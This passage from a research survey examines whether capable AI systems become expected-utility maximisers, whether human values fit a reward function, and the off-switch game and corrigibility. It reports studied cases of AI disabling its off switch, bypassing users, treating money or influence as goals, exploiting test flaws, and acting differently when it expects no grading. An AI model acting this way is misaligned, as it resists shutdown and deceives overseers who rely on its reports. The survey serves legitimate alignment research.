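and add up the score over all time steps. The agent gets 1 on every step, and any other policy gets less. If acting differently could give the agent more time, the formula needs a small repair. A robot that does nothing but twitch, with enough battery for ten steps, scores 10. By skipping one twitch to plug itself in, it could score 99 over a hundred steps. Setting the score to zero for ever after the first departure from the policy removes that incentive.

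The agent that paid three cents to get back to A also has a utility function over whole histories. The function gives 1 for buying C at the first step, B at the second and A at the third, so the agent's purchases maximise its utility. The pump harms the agent only if it cares about the cents or about what it holds at the end. Goertzel's comparison of fitted utility functions to epicycles is therefore right for functions over whole histories.

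Shah concludes that we can't infer from the theorem alone whether an AI will pursue goals, let alone dangerous ones. If the world is deterministic and the AI can predict it, most of the axioms don't apply, because they concern probabilities. The only remaining requirement is that the AI rank outcomes consistently, and it would be very strange if that alone made it dangerous.

In a follow-up, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah thinks superintelligent systems would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. He wants researchers to look for efficient alternatives. One is a system that follows instructions in ordinary language and has enough common sense not to block a new instruction to finish an old one. Another is a collection of services that each work on a bounded task, such as making a plan or carrying out one step of it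 within an hour.

Shah's hope therefore depends on whether engineers can make such designs competitive with machines that pursue long-term goals. One reader replied that competition might turn these designs back into something close to goal-directed agents. Shah admitted that he didn't know how to build the alternative designs and claimed only that nobody could yet rule them out.

### Simple utility functions over outcomes

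In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. That connection may lie in how simple the utility function is.

Shah's function is as long as the behaviour it describes. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations with two options in each. An arbitrary policy takes 1,000 bits to write down, and so does the function $U$ built from it. But if a rule of only 50 bits, such as "end with as many clean rooms as possible", predicts all 1,000 choices, the fit is very unlikely to be an accident, because at most about one policy in $2^{950}$ has a description that short. The rule also suggests what the agent will do in situation 1,001. Unlike the twitching robot, an agent that fits this rule has a reason to plug itself in.

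It is hard to specify which utility functions should count. A reader of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considered three restrictions and found a problem with each. Requiring the function to be simple excludes human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to score only the state of the world at one moment also excludes them, because people care about what happened in the past. Requiring it to be understandable to people would exclude an AI that faithfully served the values of octopuses. These are good reasons not to draw a sharp line, and an analyst who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need one.

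The money-pump argument is much more informative if the agent cares mainly about future outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to avoid waste, and an observer can identify waste without knowing every detail of what the agent did. So Yudkowsky needs the premise that capable AI systems will care more about outcomes than about how they act, and no coherence theorem establishes it.

His reply to Shah is that training will make this true. An AI could in principle have preferences that lead it to trade in circles, but if developers grade it on its results, it will score lower whenever it wastes effort this way. This is a reasonable prediction, since developers increasingly train models on long tasks and reward the result. However, it is a prediction about training, and if Turner is right, such training could produce an AI with efficient habits and no preferences about the long-term future.

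Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour but does not guarantee it. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If a cleaning robot has some tendency to plan for clean floors but also a habit of tracking mud inside, any planning it does will favour getting rid of the habit. A robot that does no planning is under no such pressure.

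How fast such a push would work matters for safety. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that the first human-level AI will act like a utility maximiser from the claim that a far more capable one will. People violate the axioms all the time and still pursue goals fairly well, so roughly human-level AI might too. Researchers could then have years to work on alignment before facing anything close to an ideal maximiser, unless AI passes through the human level very quickly.

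### Preferences with gaps

Omohundro and Yudkowsky say little about completeness, the requirement that an agent offered two options either prefer one or be indifferent between them. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the assumption that an agent must meet this requirement because it has to do something when offered a choice. He also denied that there are any theorems of the kind the argument needs. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* reviews the dispute. The betting arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

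An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Suppose someone can't rank a flat in Paris at 1,000 euros a month (A) against a flat in Rome (B). If she were indifferent, any slight change would decide her choice, so raising the Paris rent to 1,010 euros (A-minus) would make her choose Rome. Most people in her position would still be undecided. She prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

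No utility function over the three flats can represent her preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, then $u(A) = u(B)$ and $u(B) = u(A^-)$, so $u(A) = u(A^-)$, but she prefers $A$ to $A^-$.

She seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she has A and can swap it for B, and if she does, she can then swap B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against her preferences. If she tosses a coin to decide each time, she has a one-in-four chance of ending up with A-minus, when she could have kept the same flat at a lower rent.

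But she doesn't have to make both exchanges. Thornley gives a rule that avoids the loss by forbidding her to take any option worse than one she has already turned down. If she trades A for B, she must then refuse A-minus and keep B. If she doesn't trade, she keeps A. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

The rule never requires an agent to choose an option it likes less if the agent has transitive preferences, knows what offers it will face and can reason backwards from them. Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but B is worse than A, so the rule requires it to choose C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that knew these choices were coming would have seen that both later options were worse than A and would not have turned A down. Agents without that foresight can lose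 out, but the cause may be their ignorance rather than a fault in their preferences.

Following the rule also requires remembering which options were given up. The rule allows someone who starts with B and has never been offered A to accept A-minus, but not someone who gave up A for B, even though both are choosing between B and A-minus.

Thornley has proposed using gaps to build an AI that lets people shut it down. An AI that prefers working until Friday to working until Tuesday has a reason to disable its off switch. If it has a gap between the two, an extra day's output is not enough to make it prefer the later shutdown, so it has no positive reason to give anything up to disable the switch.

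### Whether gaps survive

John Wentworth had once argued that systems with gaps could be perfectly efficient. Nate Soares changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a system has a reason to fill in its gaps. They picture it as a committee whose members each have a veto. John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. Leaving out the toppings that both rank best and worst, their utilities are:

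| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how either compares with anchovy. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. When they have mushroom, they are offered anchovy, and John vetoes the trade. When they have anchovy, they are offered pepperoni, and David vetoes it. David's average utility is therefore 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to drop their vetoes, both trades go through, and David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. When the offers are less balanced, they can use a lottery to decide whose veto to drop.

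After the agreement, the pair always ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so a utility function over toppings describes them. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same of any system with gaps like these that can make binding agreements, commit itself in advance or modify itself. They add that a designer or a training process could fill the gaps. They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, it assumes that the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement, and that they expect the same offers.

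Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can avoid such losses while keeping its preferences incomplete. His agent chooses between whole plans instead of single trades. At each point it rejects any plan that is worse than another available plan, and among the acceptable ones it avoids any that was worse than another at an earlier stage. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. The result covers agents that work backwards from the end and agents that commit to a plan at the start. It also covers agents that reconsider at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

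In the pizza example, this method would reject the plan of refusing both trades, because John and David are each better off if the pair accepts both. They could get the benefit of the agreement just by looking ahead.

Another worry is that the rule fills the gaps in the agent's preferences, because each refusal limits what the agent may do later. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it chose arbitrarily and has not come to prefer hay. He also proves that when an agent meets choices it never anticipated, the rule fills no gaps unless new options appear. If they do, the number of options that the agent can't rank against one another limits how much the rule can fill in.

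A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this merely moves all the filling-in to the first moment. The pizzas show why that is a serious point. Give David's utility a weight of $w$ and John's a weight of $1-w$. If the pair can also randomise between plans, every plan that can't be improved for one without hurting the other maximises

$$w\,EU_{\text{David}} + (1-w)\,EU_{\text{John}}$$

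for some value of $w$. With equal weights, accepting both trades is best. So an observer who watches the chosen plan unfold can fit one ordinary utility function to it. Before the choice, nothing determined what $w$ would be, and in that sense the gap was real. Petersen's theorems show that this freedom costs nothing, but they do not show that the resulting behaviour would look unlike a utility maximiser's.

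An AI with a preferential gap between shutdown on Tuesday and shutdown on Friday has no need to disable its off switch, but it may still do so. If it arbitrarily picked a plan that included disabling the switch, it would reliably carry that plan out. The first choice of plan is therefore the important one, and designers would need a further rule about which permitted plan the AI picks.

Developers would also need a way to create the gaps and keep them. Thornley's proposal depends on this being possible, but ordinary training seems to work against it. A reward is a number, so any two results either tie or one scores higher. An AI rewarded for its total output would always score slightly higher for working until Friday. To preserve a gap, developers would have to avoid consistently rewarding the longer run, and then make sure that the AI did not fill the gap when it modified itself or built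 a successor.

### What inconsistency costs

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that avoiding exploitation is worth as much as the argument assumes. To exploit an AI's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. In practice, people usually take advantage of others through lies, threats or better information, and a perfectly consistent agent is vulnerable to all of these. An AI company might do better to teach its system about the stock market than to remove every circular preference.

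Consistency also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. Changing an agent's preferences to make them consistent can also look bad to the agent. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will give up resources to turn C into A, which the original AI considers worse.

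Bales points out that some successful organisations are vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose three board members rank the same options from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majority votes then favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Companies under fierce competition still let their boards vote, presumably because such cycles rarely cost them much or because voting has other benefits.

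He also notes that nobody has found a true money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that considers some disaster incomparably bad might pay a cent to reduce the risk of it by 10 per cent, or even by a billionth of 1 per cent. Such payments may show poor judgement, but each one lowers the risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss.

These points work well against the idea that an AI must be consistent because somebody will otherwise exploit it. They work less well against the concern that inconsistency causes waste even without an adversary. The hospital administrator loses 29 lives although nobody is trying to exploit him. An AI that manages factories or research budgets would constantly face similar decisions, and its developers would see some of the waste in its results. Pressure towards consistency should therefore be strongest where an AI repeatedly divides measurable resources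 between competing uses. It should be weaker for choices that are rare or hard to score, which may well include whether to accept shutdown.

Bales himself expects some pressure of this kind to bring AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in common situations and in those where exploitation is a real danger, but not necessarily very close. To support a stronger conclusion, Yudkowsky would have to show that inconsistency continues to cause significant losses across nearly everything a capable AI does. Bales's position requires the remaining losses to be too small to justify the effort of removing them, and that effort may shrink as AI takes over more of the work of training AI. Experiments that measure how consistently language models choose can show how much this pressure has affected models so far, but not how much it eventually will.

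## Whether what people want can be written as a reward function

Even if every capable AI comes to maximise some utility function, its developers still have to find a good one. Mathematicians can work out precisely which goals a reward can express. Finding the right reward for a goal as broad as helping people is much harder, and some philosophers doubt that one exists.

### What a reward can express

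Sutton's reward hypothesis is trivially true for a single fixed behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer who knows what the agent should do in every state can give it a reward of 1 for doing that and −1 for anything else. But this designer already has the policy, so they don't need a learning algorithm to find it. The hypothesis matters more when the designer can rank results without knowing how to bring about the best ones.

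*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when rewards can express preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function represents them. The designer can then set each step's reward to the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating such a reward can require remembering everything that has happened.

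Standard reinforcement learning uses a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Let $t$ be a step, and let $A$ and $B$ be two futures that could follow it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair of futures. They proved that preferences have a Markov reward, with a discount that can vary from step to step, if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

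Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step can weaken a person's preference between two futures but cannot reverse it. For example, someone may prefer lunch to a walk, but prefer the walk if they have just had lunch. No reward based on the latest step can represent this unless the description of the current state includes how hungry the person is.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found failures for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. A small case shows what goes wrong. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, starting in room 1. In each room it can turn left (L) or right (R), and its owner wants it to do the same thing in both. The policies LL and RR are therefore acceptable, while LR and RL are not. If the robot does $X$ in room 1 and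 $Y$ in room 2, its return is

$$V(XY) = \frac{r_1(X) + \gamma\, r_2(Y)}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Adding up the returns of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding up the returns of the other two. Therefore

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

If LL and RR both had higher returns than LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward ranks both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

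The fix is to include the robot's last move in the state and reward the robot for repeating it. Bowling and colleagues note that adding memory to the state also resolves a similar two-state counterexample from Abel and colleagues.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a small environment and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is more worrying for AI safety than the two-room example, because nobody can list in advance every environment in which an advanced AI will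 work.

### Constraints and several objectives

Memory does not help with goals that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose a robot's owner wants as many clean rooms as possible, provided the robot breaks no more than half a vase a day on average. Plan A cleans one room a day and breaks nothing. Plan B cleans three rooms a day and breaks one vase, which is over the limit, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and does nothing on tails. Following A on heads gives a daily average of half a room and no broken vases. Following B on heads gives 1.5 rooms and half a vase, which is within the limit, so the owner now prefers B, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

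Bowling and colleagues conclude from a similar example that an objective with this kind of constraint is not always a goal in their sense. Their conclusion is consistent, but it won't satisfy an owner who wanted a limit on broken vases. A fixed penalty for each broken vase would restore independence, but it is a different rule, because the robot would then break a vase whenever doing so let it clean enough extra rooms.

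The completeness requirement also limits which goals a reward function can encode. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that for any two outcomes, the goal must rank one higher or treat them as equally good, so a reward function cannot represent a person who finds flats in Paris and Rome incomparable.

"Reward is Enough", a paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, argues that a simple reward could produce broad intelligence. In one of its examples, an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and so might learn about tides, build tools and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who study reinforcement learning with several objectives, object to the paper and note how closely this agent resembles the paperclip maximiser. They want developers to give agents separate rewards for safety, law and social norms, as well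 as for the main task.

Adding these rewards together with fixed weights can rule out the best compromise. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. With any weights that add up to 1, the third plan scores 4 overall and at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

Sutton once told the group that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In this example he is right in one sense, because a single number equal to the lower of the two scores picks the balanced plan. But that number depends on the totals for the whole trip, so the robot receives no reward until the end, which slows learning. Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give the agent the separate scores and a rule for combining them. If users' priorities change, the agent can then apply a new rule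 without relearning from scratch. Their method still combines the scores into one number when the agent chooses, so it still uses a utility function but handles it better.

### When a slightly wrong reward does harm

Most of these limits have a remedy if the designer can state the goal exactly. In practice designers use proxies, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines when a proxy is safe to optimise. It defines a proxy and a true reward as "hackable" if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. Its main theorem is that when the agent can follow any policy, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

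A coin toss shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose that cleaning nothing, the kitchen or the whole house is truly worth 0, 1 or 3, and that the proxy gives 0, 2 or 3. Both put the three plans in the same order. But a coin toss between cleaning the whole house and cleaning nothing is truly worth 1.5 on average, more than the kitchen's 1, while its average proxy score is also 1.5, less than the kitchen's 2.

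If the agent has only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but they can be fragile. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. This proxy is unhackable. If cleaning the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning only the kitchen, which is now worth more to the owner.

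The theorem does not show that optimising a proxy usually ends badly, because a pair counts as hackable even if the two reward functions disagree only slightly, or only about policies that training would never reach. A pair also counts if the behaviour the proxy overlooks is good. In the paper's example, an agent solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and its proxy would not reward it for doing so.

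Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimising a proxy too strongly lowers the true reward. They trained policies in small artificial environments, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and increased the strength of optimisation. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then fell. In the rest, the strongest optimisation did at least as well as any weaker one.

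Optimising a proxy reward can at first raise the true reward and later lower it, and the reason is geometric. Each policy can be plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy's direction at first improves both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

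For example, suppose a robot has three units of battery charge. Polishing a table takes one unit and washing a floor takes two. The owner cares only about floors, but the proxy counts tables and floors equally. An algorithm that raises the proxy as directly as possible first increases both equally, until the robot polishes one table and washes one floor. This uses the whole battery, so the algorithm can raise the proxy further only by giving up floors for tables. It ends with three polished tables and no clean floors, having raised the proxy from 0 to 2 to 3 while the number of clean floors went from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

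Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training in time. It requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two directions, and stops training when the proxy's rise per unit of change in behaviour falls below $\sin\theta$ times its unobstructed rate. In the battery example the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71 per cent of the unobstructed rate. Once the robot starts trading floors for tables, the rate falls to 32 per cent, so the rule stops training at one table and one floor, whereas a perfect reward would have got the owner 1.5 floors.

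The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. For an advanced AI, finding $\theta$ would be the hard part, because it requires some independent way to judge how wrong the proxy is.

### Rewards that mix means with ends

A reward function at a small angle to the true one can still lead to bad outcomes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or hates them and eats them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

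Their mathematical example has three states, which could stand for ordinary life, an airport and a holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day at the airport −1, and a day of holiday 20. The traveller needs 100 ordinary days on average before each trip, and a holiday always leads back to ordinary life. Taking trips whenever possible is therefore worth $(20 - 1)/102 \approx 0.19$ a day.

Suppose an assistant sees the traveller go to the airport willingly and concludes that a day there is worth 1. It then values taking trips at $21/102 \approx 0.21$ a day and staying at the airport forever at 1 a day, so it chooses the airport. The traveller gets −1 every day, the worst average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even slightly confusing means with ends has this result, if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

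They also show how ordinary reward learning can cause the mistake. Suppose people compare very short clips of behaviour and judge each clip partly by where it is likely to lead. The standard method assumes people judge only what the clip contains. With enough data, it learns a reward that measures how promising each state is instead of how good it is. With longer clips, it learns a blend of the two.

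The result holds only in environments where the agent has a means to its goal that it can prolong indefinitely. Money, influence and computing power are plausible candidates. Instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will seek these as means to its goal, and this mistake would make them part of the goal itself.

### Learning the objective from people

In Russell's assistance games, the machine has to learn the person's utility function rather than being given a fixed objective in advance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states as a principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about that function.

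*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this model to study whether a robot would let people switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is and chooses correctly. The two main options are worth

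$$\text{acting: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{deferring: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

so the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, the advantage of deferring to a rational, informed person over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

A robot's gain from letting a person correct it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would turn out good or bad. An agent therefore has a reason to let people correct its reward, because the correction gives the agent useful information. Silver and Sutton never explained why an agent would allow this.

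The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. A small chance of human error is then enough to tip the balance. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, with $p$ at least one half, and let $q$ be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. Acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p - 10q$, so the robot prefers to defer only if

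$$q < 1 - p$$

In other words, it defers if it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be. At $p = 0.6$ it tolerates an error rate of up to 40 per cent, but at $p = 0.99$ it tolerates only 1 per cent. This is often sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI much more capable than its developers may regard them roughly as the car should regard the toddler.

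Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that if the robot has other ways to learn what people want, it may prefer to disable its off switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

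Ryan Carey raised another objection, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses. Whether the machine defers depends on its model of the person, which can be wrong. If the robot in the first example models the person as deciding no better than a coin toss, it values deferring at 1 and acting at 2, so it acts even if the person never makes a mistake. Similarly, a machine that starts with the wrong assumptions about what people could want may study them for a long time and become confident of the wrong answer. Assistance games replace the task of writing down human values with that of describing how human behaviour reveals them, which may be easier but could still be hard.

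Deference can also fail when the machine's model is right and the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant is about to run some code that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

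| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So the assistant that serves the person best acts without asking half the time.

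If the assistant could report everything it had seen, it could safely leave every decision to the person. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person some more information, or letting the pair exchange limited messages, made the best assistant defer less. An advanced AI may see much that its users don't, so it could often have a good reason to bypass them, and they would have trouble telling that reason from a bad one.

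Other researchers therefore do not rely on uncertainty alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the shutdown instruction part of what the person communicates, and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in a version of Garber's game, a small set of separate utilities guarantees corrigibility, meaning that the machine lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes that approach as lexicographic, because a higher-ranked utility always takes priority over a lower one.

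Suppose a reward function is a weighted sum in which obeying a shutdown instruction has a weight of 1,000 and finishing a task has a weight of 10. The machine will give up almost 1 percentage point of its chance of obeying in order to finish. Under a lexicographic order that ranks obeying first, it will not give up any. The lexicographic order looks safer here, but it violates the continuity axiom, so no single reward function can represent it.

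Until recently, assistance games were also too hard to compute for anything but toy problems. "The Oversight Game" credits a 2025 system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable method. The system helped people build things in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. This is good evidence that a machine can learn which of very many goals a person has. But a building in Minecraft is a definite goal, and human values as a whole may not form one.

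### Whether there is a function to find

Population ethics gives the clearest mathematical reason to doubt that what people want can be written as a reward function. Suppose a world has one billion people whose lives are each worth 100, and another billion whose lives are worth 10 are added without affecting anyone else. Most people would say this is no worse, since the extra people are glad to be alive. A world of two billion people whose lives are all worth 60 seems better than this enlarged world, because it is more equal and has a higher total and average. Repeating these two steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. By these judgments, each stage is at least as good as the one before, yet most people would deny that the final world is better than the first.

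Every utility function ranks outcomes transitively, so it has to violate at least one of these three judgements. Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems of this kind. A machine could leave some pairs of worlds unranked, or assign probabilities to several complete rankings. In the second case, the theorems set a minimum on its uncertainty. Here, at least one of the three judgements must have a probability of one third or more of being violated.

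Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the difficulty affects every fixed specification of values, including assistance games. He combines three older philosophical problems. The first is David Hume's point that facts about what people do never entail what anyone ought to do. A person who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep commitment, following the crowd or misreading the question. The second is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no weighting of them is correct. The third is the frame problem, which Spizzirri extends to values by arguing that an AI changes the world in which people defined its values, so the old definitions stop fitting.

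In one of his examples, about consent, developers train an assistant to get explicit approval before it does anything important. Over time it becomes close to its users, who approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has done what the specification required, but nobody had asked whether consent counts when the assistant has cultivated the trust behind it. He thinks principles written in ordinary language have the same weakness, because telling a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it.

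Hume's point is too weak for Spizzirri's argument. Children also learn values from what people do and say, and if behaviour can't ground values for a machine, it is unclear how it can for a child. The argument from Berlin is a stronger objection to a complete ranking than to a machine that has to act. Spizzirri says a machine facing incomparable options must weight them implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and that an arbitrary choice abandons alignment. But a person who can't rank Paris against Rome may choose either without betraying her values. Arbitrary choice is a problem only if some of the unranked options are unacceptable.

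The consent example is the most persuasive part of the paper. It is a particular problem for assistance games, in which the machine learns from behaviour it can also influence. Spizzirri objects only to specifications that have stopped changing in response to their effects, and he grants that a fixed one is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

### What researchers mean by human values

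Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what alignment researchers assume about values. They took four influential papers on training models with human feedback, found 576 papers that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment in earnest. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. They found that:

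- 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values.
- 90 per cent treated values as measurable.
- 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9 per cent used principles.
- 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation.
- 91 per cent did not say whose values they meant.

Only 29 of the 94 stated how many people had rated the models' answers, and the number was usually below 100.

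Some of these counts are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between readers at about 85 per cent, but their figures for individual questions average 70 per cent. Agreement was 89 per cent on whether a paper treated values as measurable but only 51 per cent on whether it treated them as unchanging, so their finding that 53 per cent of papers treated values as unchanging means little. The choice of starting papers also affects the counts, because papers that cite work on learning from human preferences will tend to use preferences. Other alignment research might look different.

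The counts don't show that the habit is a mistake. To argue that it is, Smart and colleagues draw on a 2024 critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues of the "preferentist" approach. Its assumptions are that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means maximising preference satisfaction, and that matching AI to data about preferences makes it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want models of how people evaluate and weigh their values with limited time and thought.

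Alice does prefer vegetables, but her reason determines whether she would still prefer them if a healthy ice cream came on sale. An AI that had learned only her choices would keep serving vegetables. A richer utility function could include her health and her taste in food, so the example is only an argument against reading utilities directly from choices. The impossibility theorems are the better argument against utility functions in general.

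### Whether a rough objective is enough

Many alignment researchers think they can leave these questions open. Smart and colleagues quote the phrase "No need to solve human values" from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are or how to combine them.

The hardest cases for a utility function involve comparisons that few machines will have to make. A coding assistant doesn't need to rank populations of different sizes, and people who disagree about liberty and equality still agree that it shouldn't cause a blackout. A partial ranking could put the outcomes that nearly everyone rejects at the bottom and leave much of the rest unranked. The results on proxies also allow for rough objectives when optimisation is limited. True reward did not fall in most of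 Karwowski's experiments, and the geometric explanation implies that gentle optimisation of a rough proxy helps at first, as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees.

However, an objective that only has to prevent catastrophe may still have to be long. In Marklund and colleagues' theorem about fixed objectives, the large amount of information was needed to avoid catastrophe, not to achieve the best result. A partial ranking can leave harmful options unranked, and a strong optimiser is more likely than a weak one to find such an option and have a use for it.

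Burns and colleagues' assumption is therefore most plausible for systems whose mistakes people can notice and correct, and Spizzirri accepts a fixed specification for the same systems. A rough objective might still be enough for a more capable system if the system kept accepting corrections. In the off-switch game, it has a reason to accept them only while it believes people know something about their own interests that it doesn't.

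## Whether trained models pursue their reward

Developers usually correct a model by changing what they reward. If the model cares about doing what people ask, this can improve its understanding of their requests. But a model that cares about its score may only learn something new about the scorer, and it could return to its old behaviour when it expects not to be scored.

### Exploiting a test, pleasing a grader and valuing reward

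People often conflate three claims about trained models: that they exploit flaws in tests, that they reason about what a grader will score highly, and that they value reward for its own sake. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a set of unit tests or another model.

Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, and the evidence for it is an output that passes the test without doing the task. A system can do this without having any concept of reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an agent trained on a boat-racing game that went round in circles instead of finishing the race because circling earned more points.

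A model seeks reward when it chooses an action because it expects a grader to reward it, which need not involve cheating. Meinke describes a model that could hard-code the expected answers to its unit tests, but solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. Its output is exactly what the developers wanted, so to detect the motive, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

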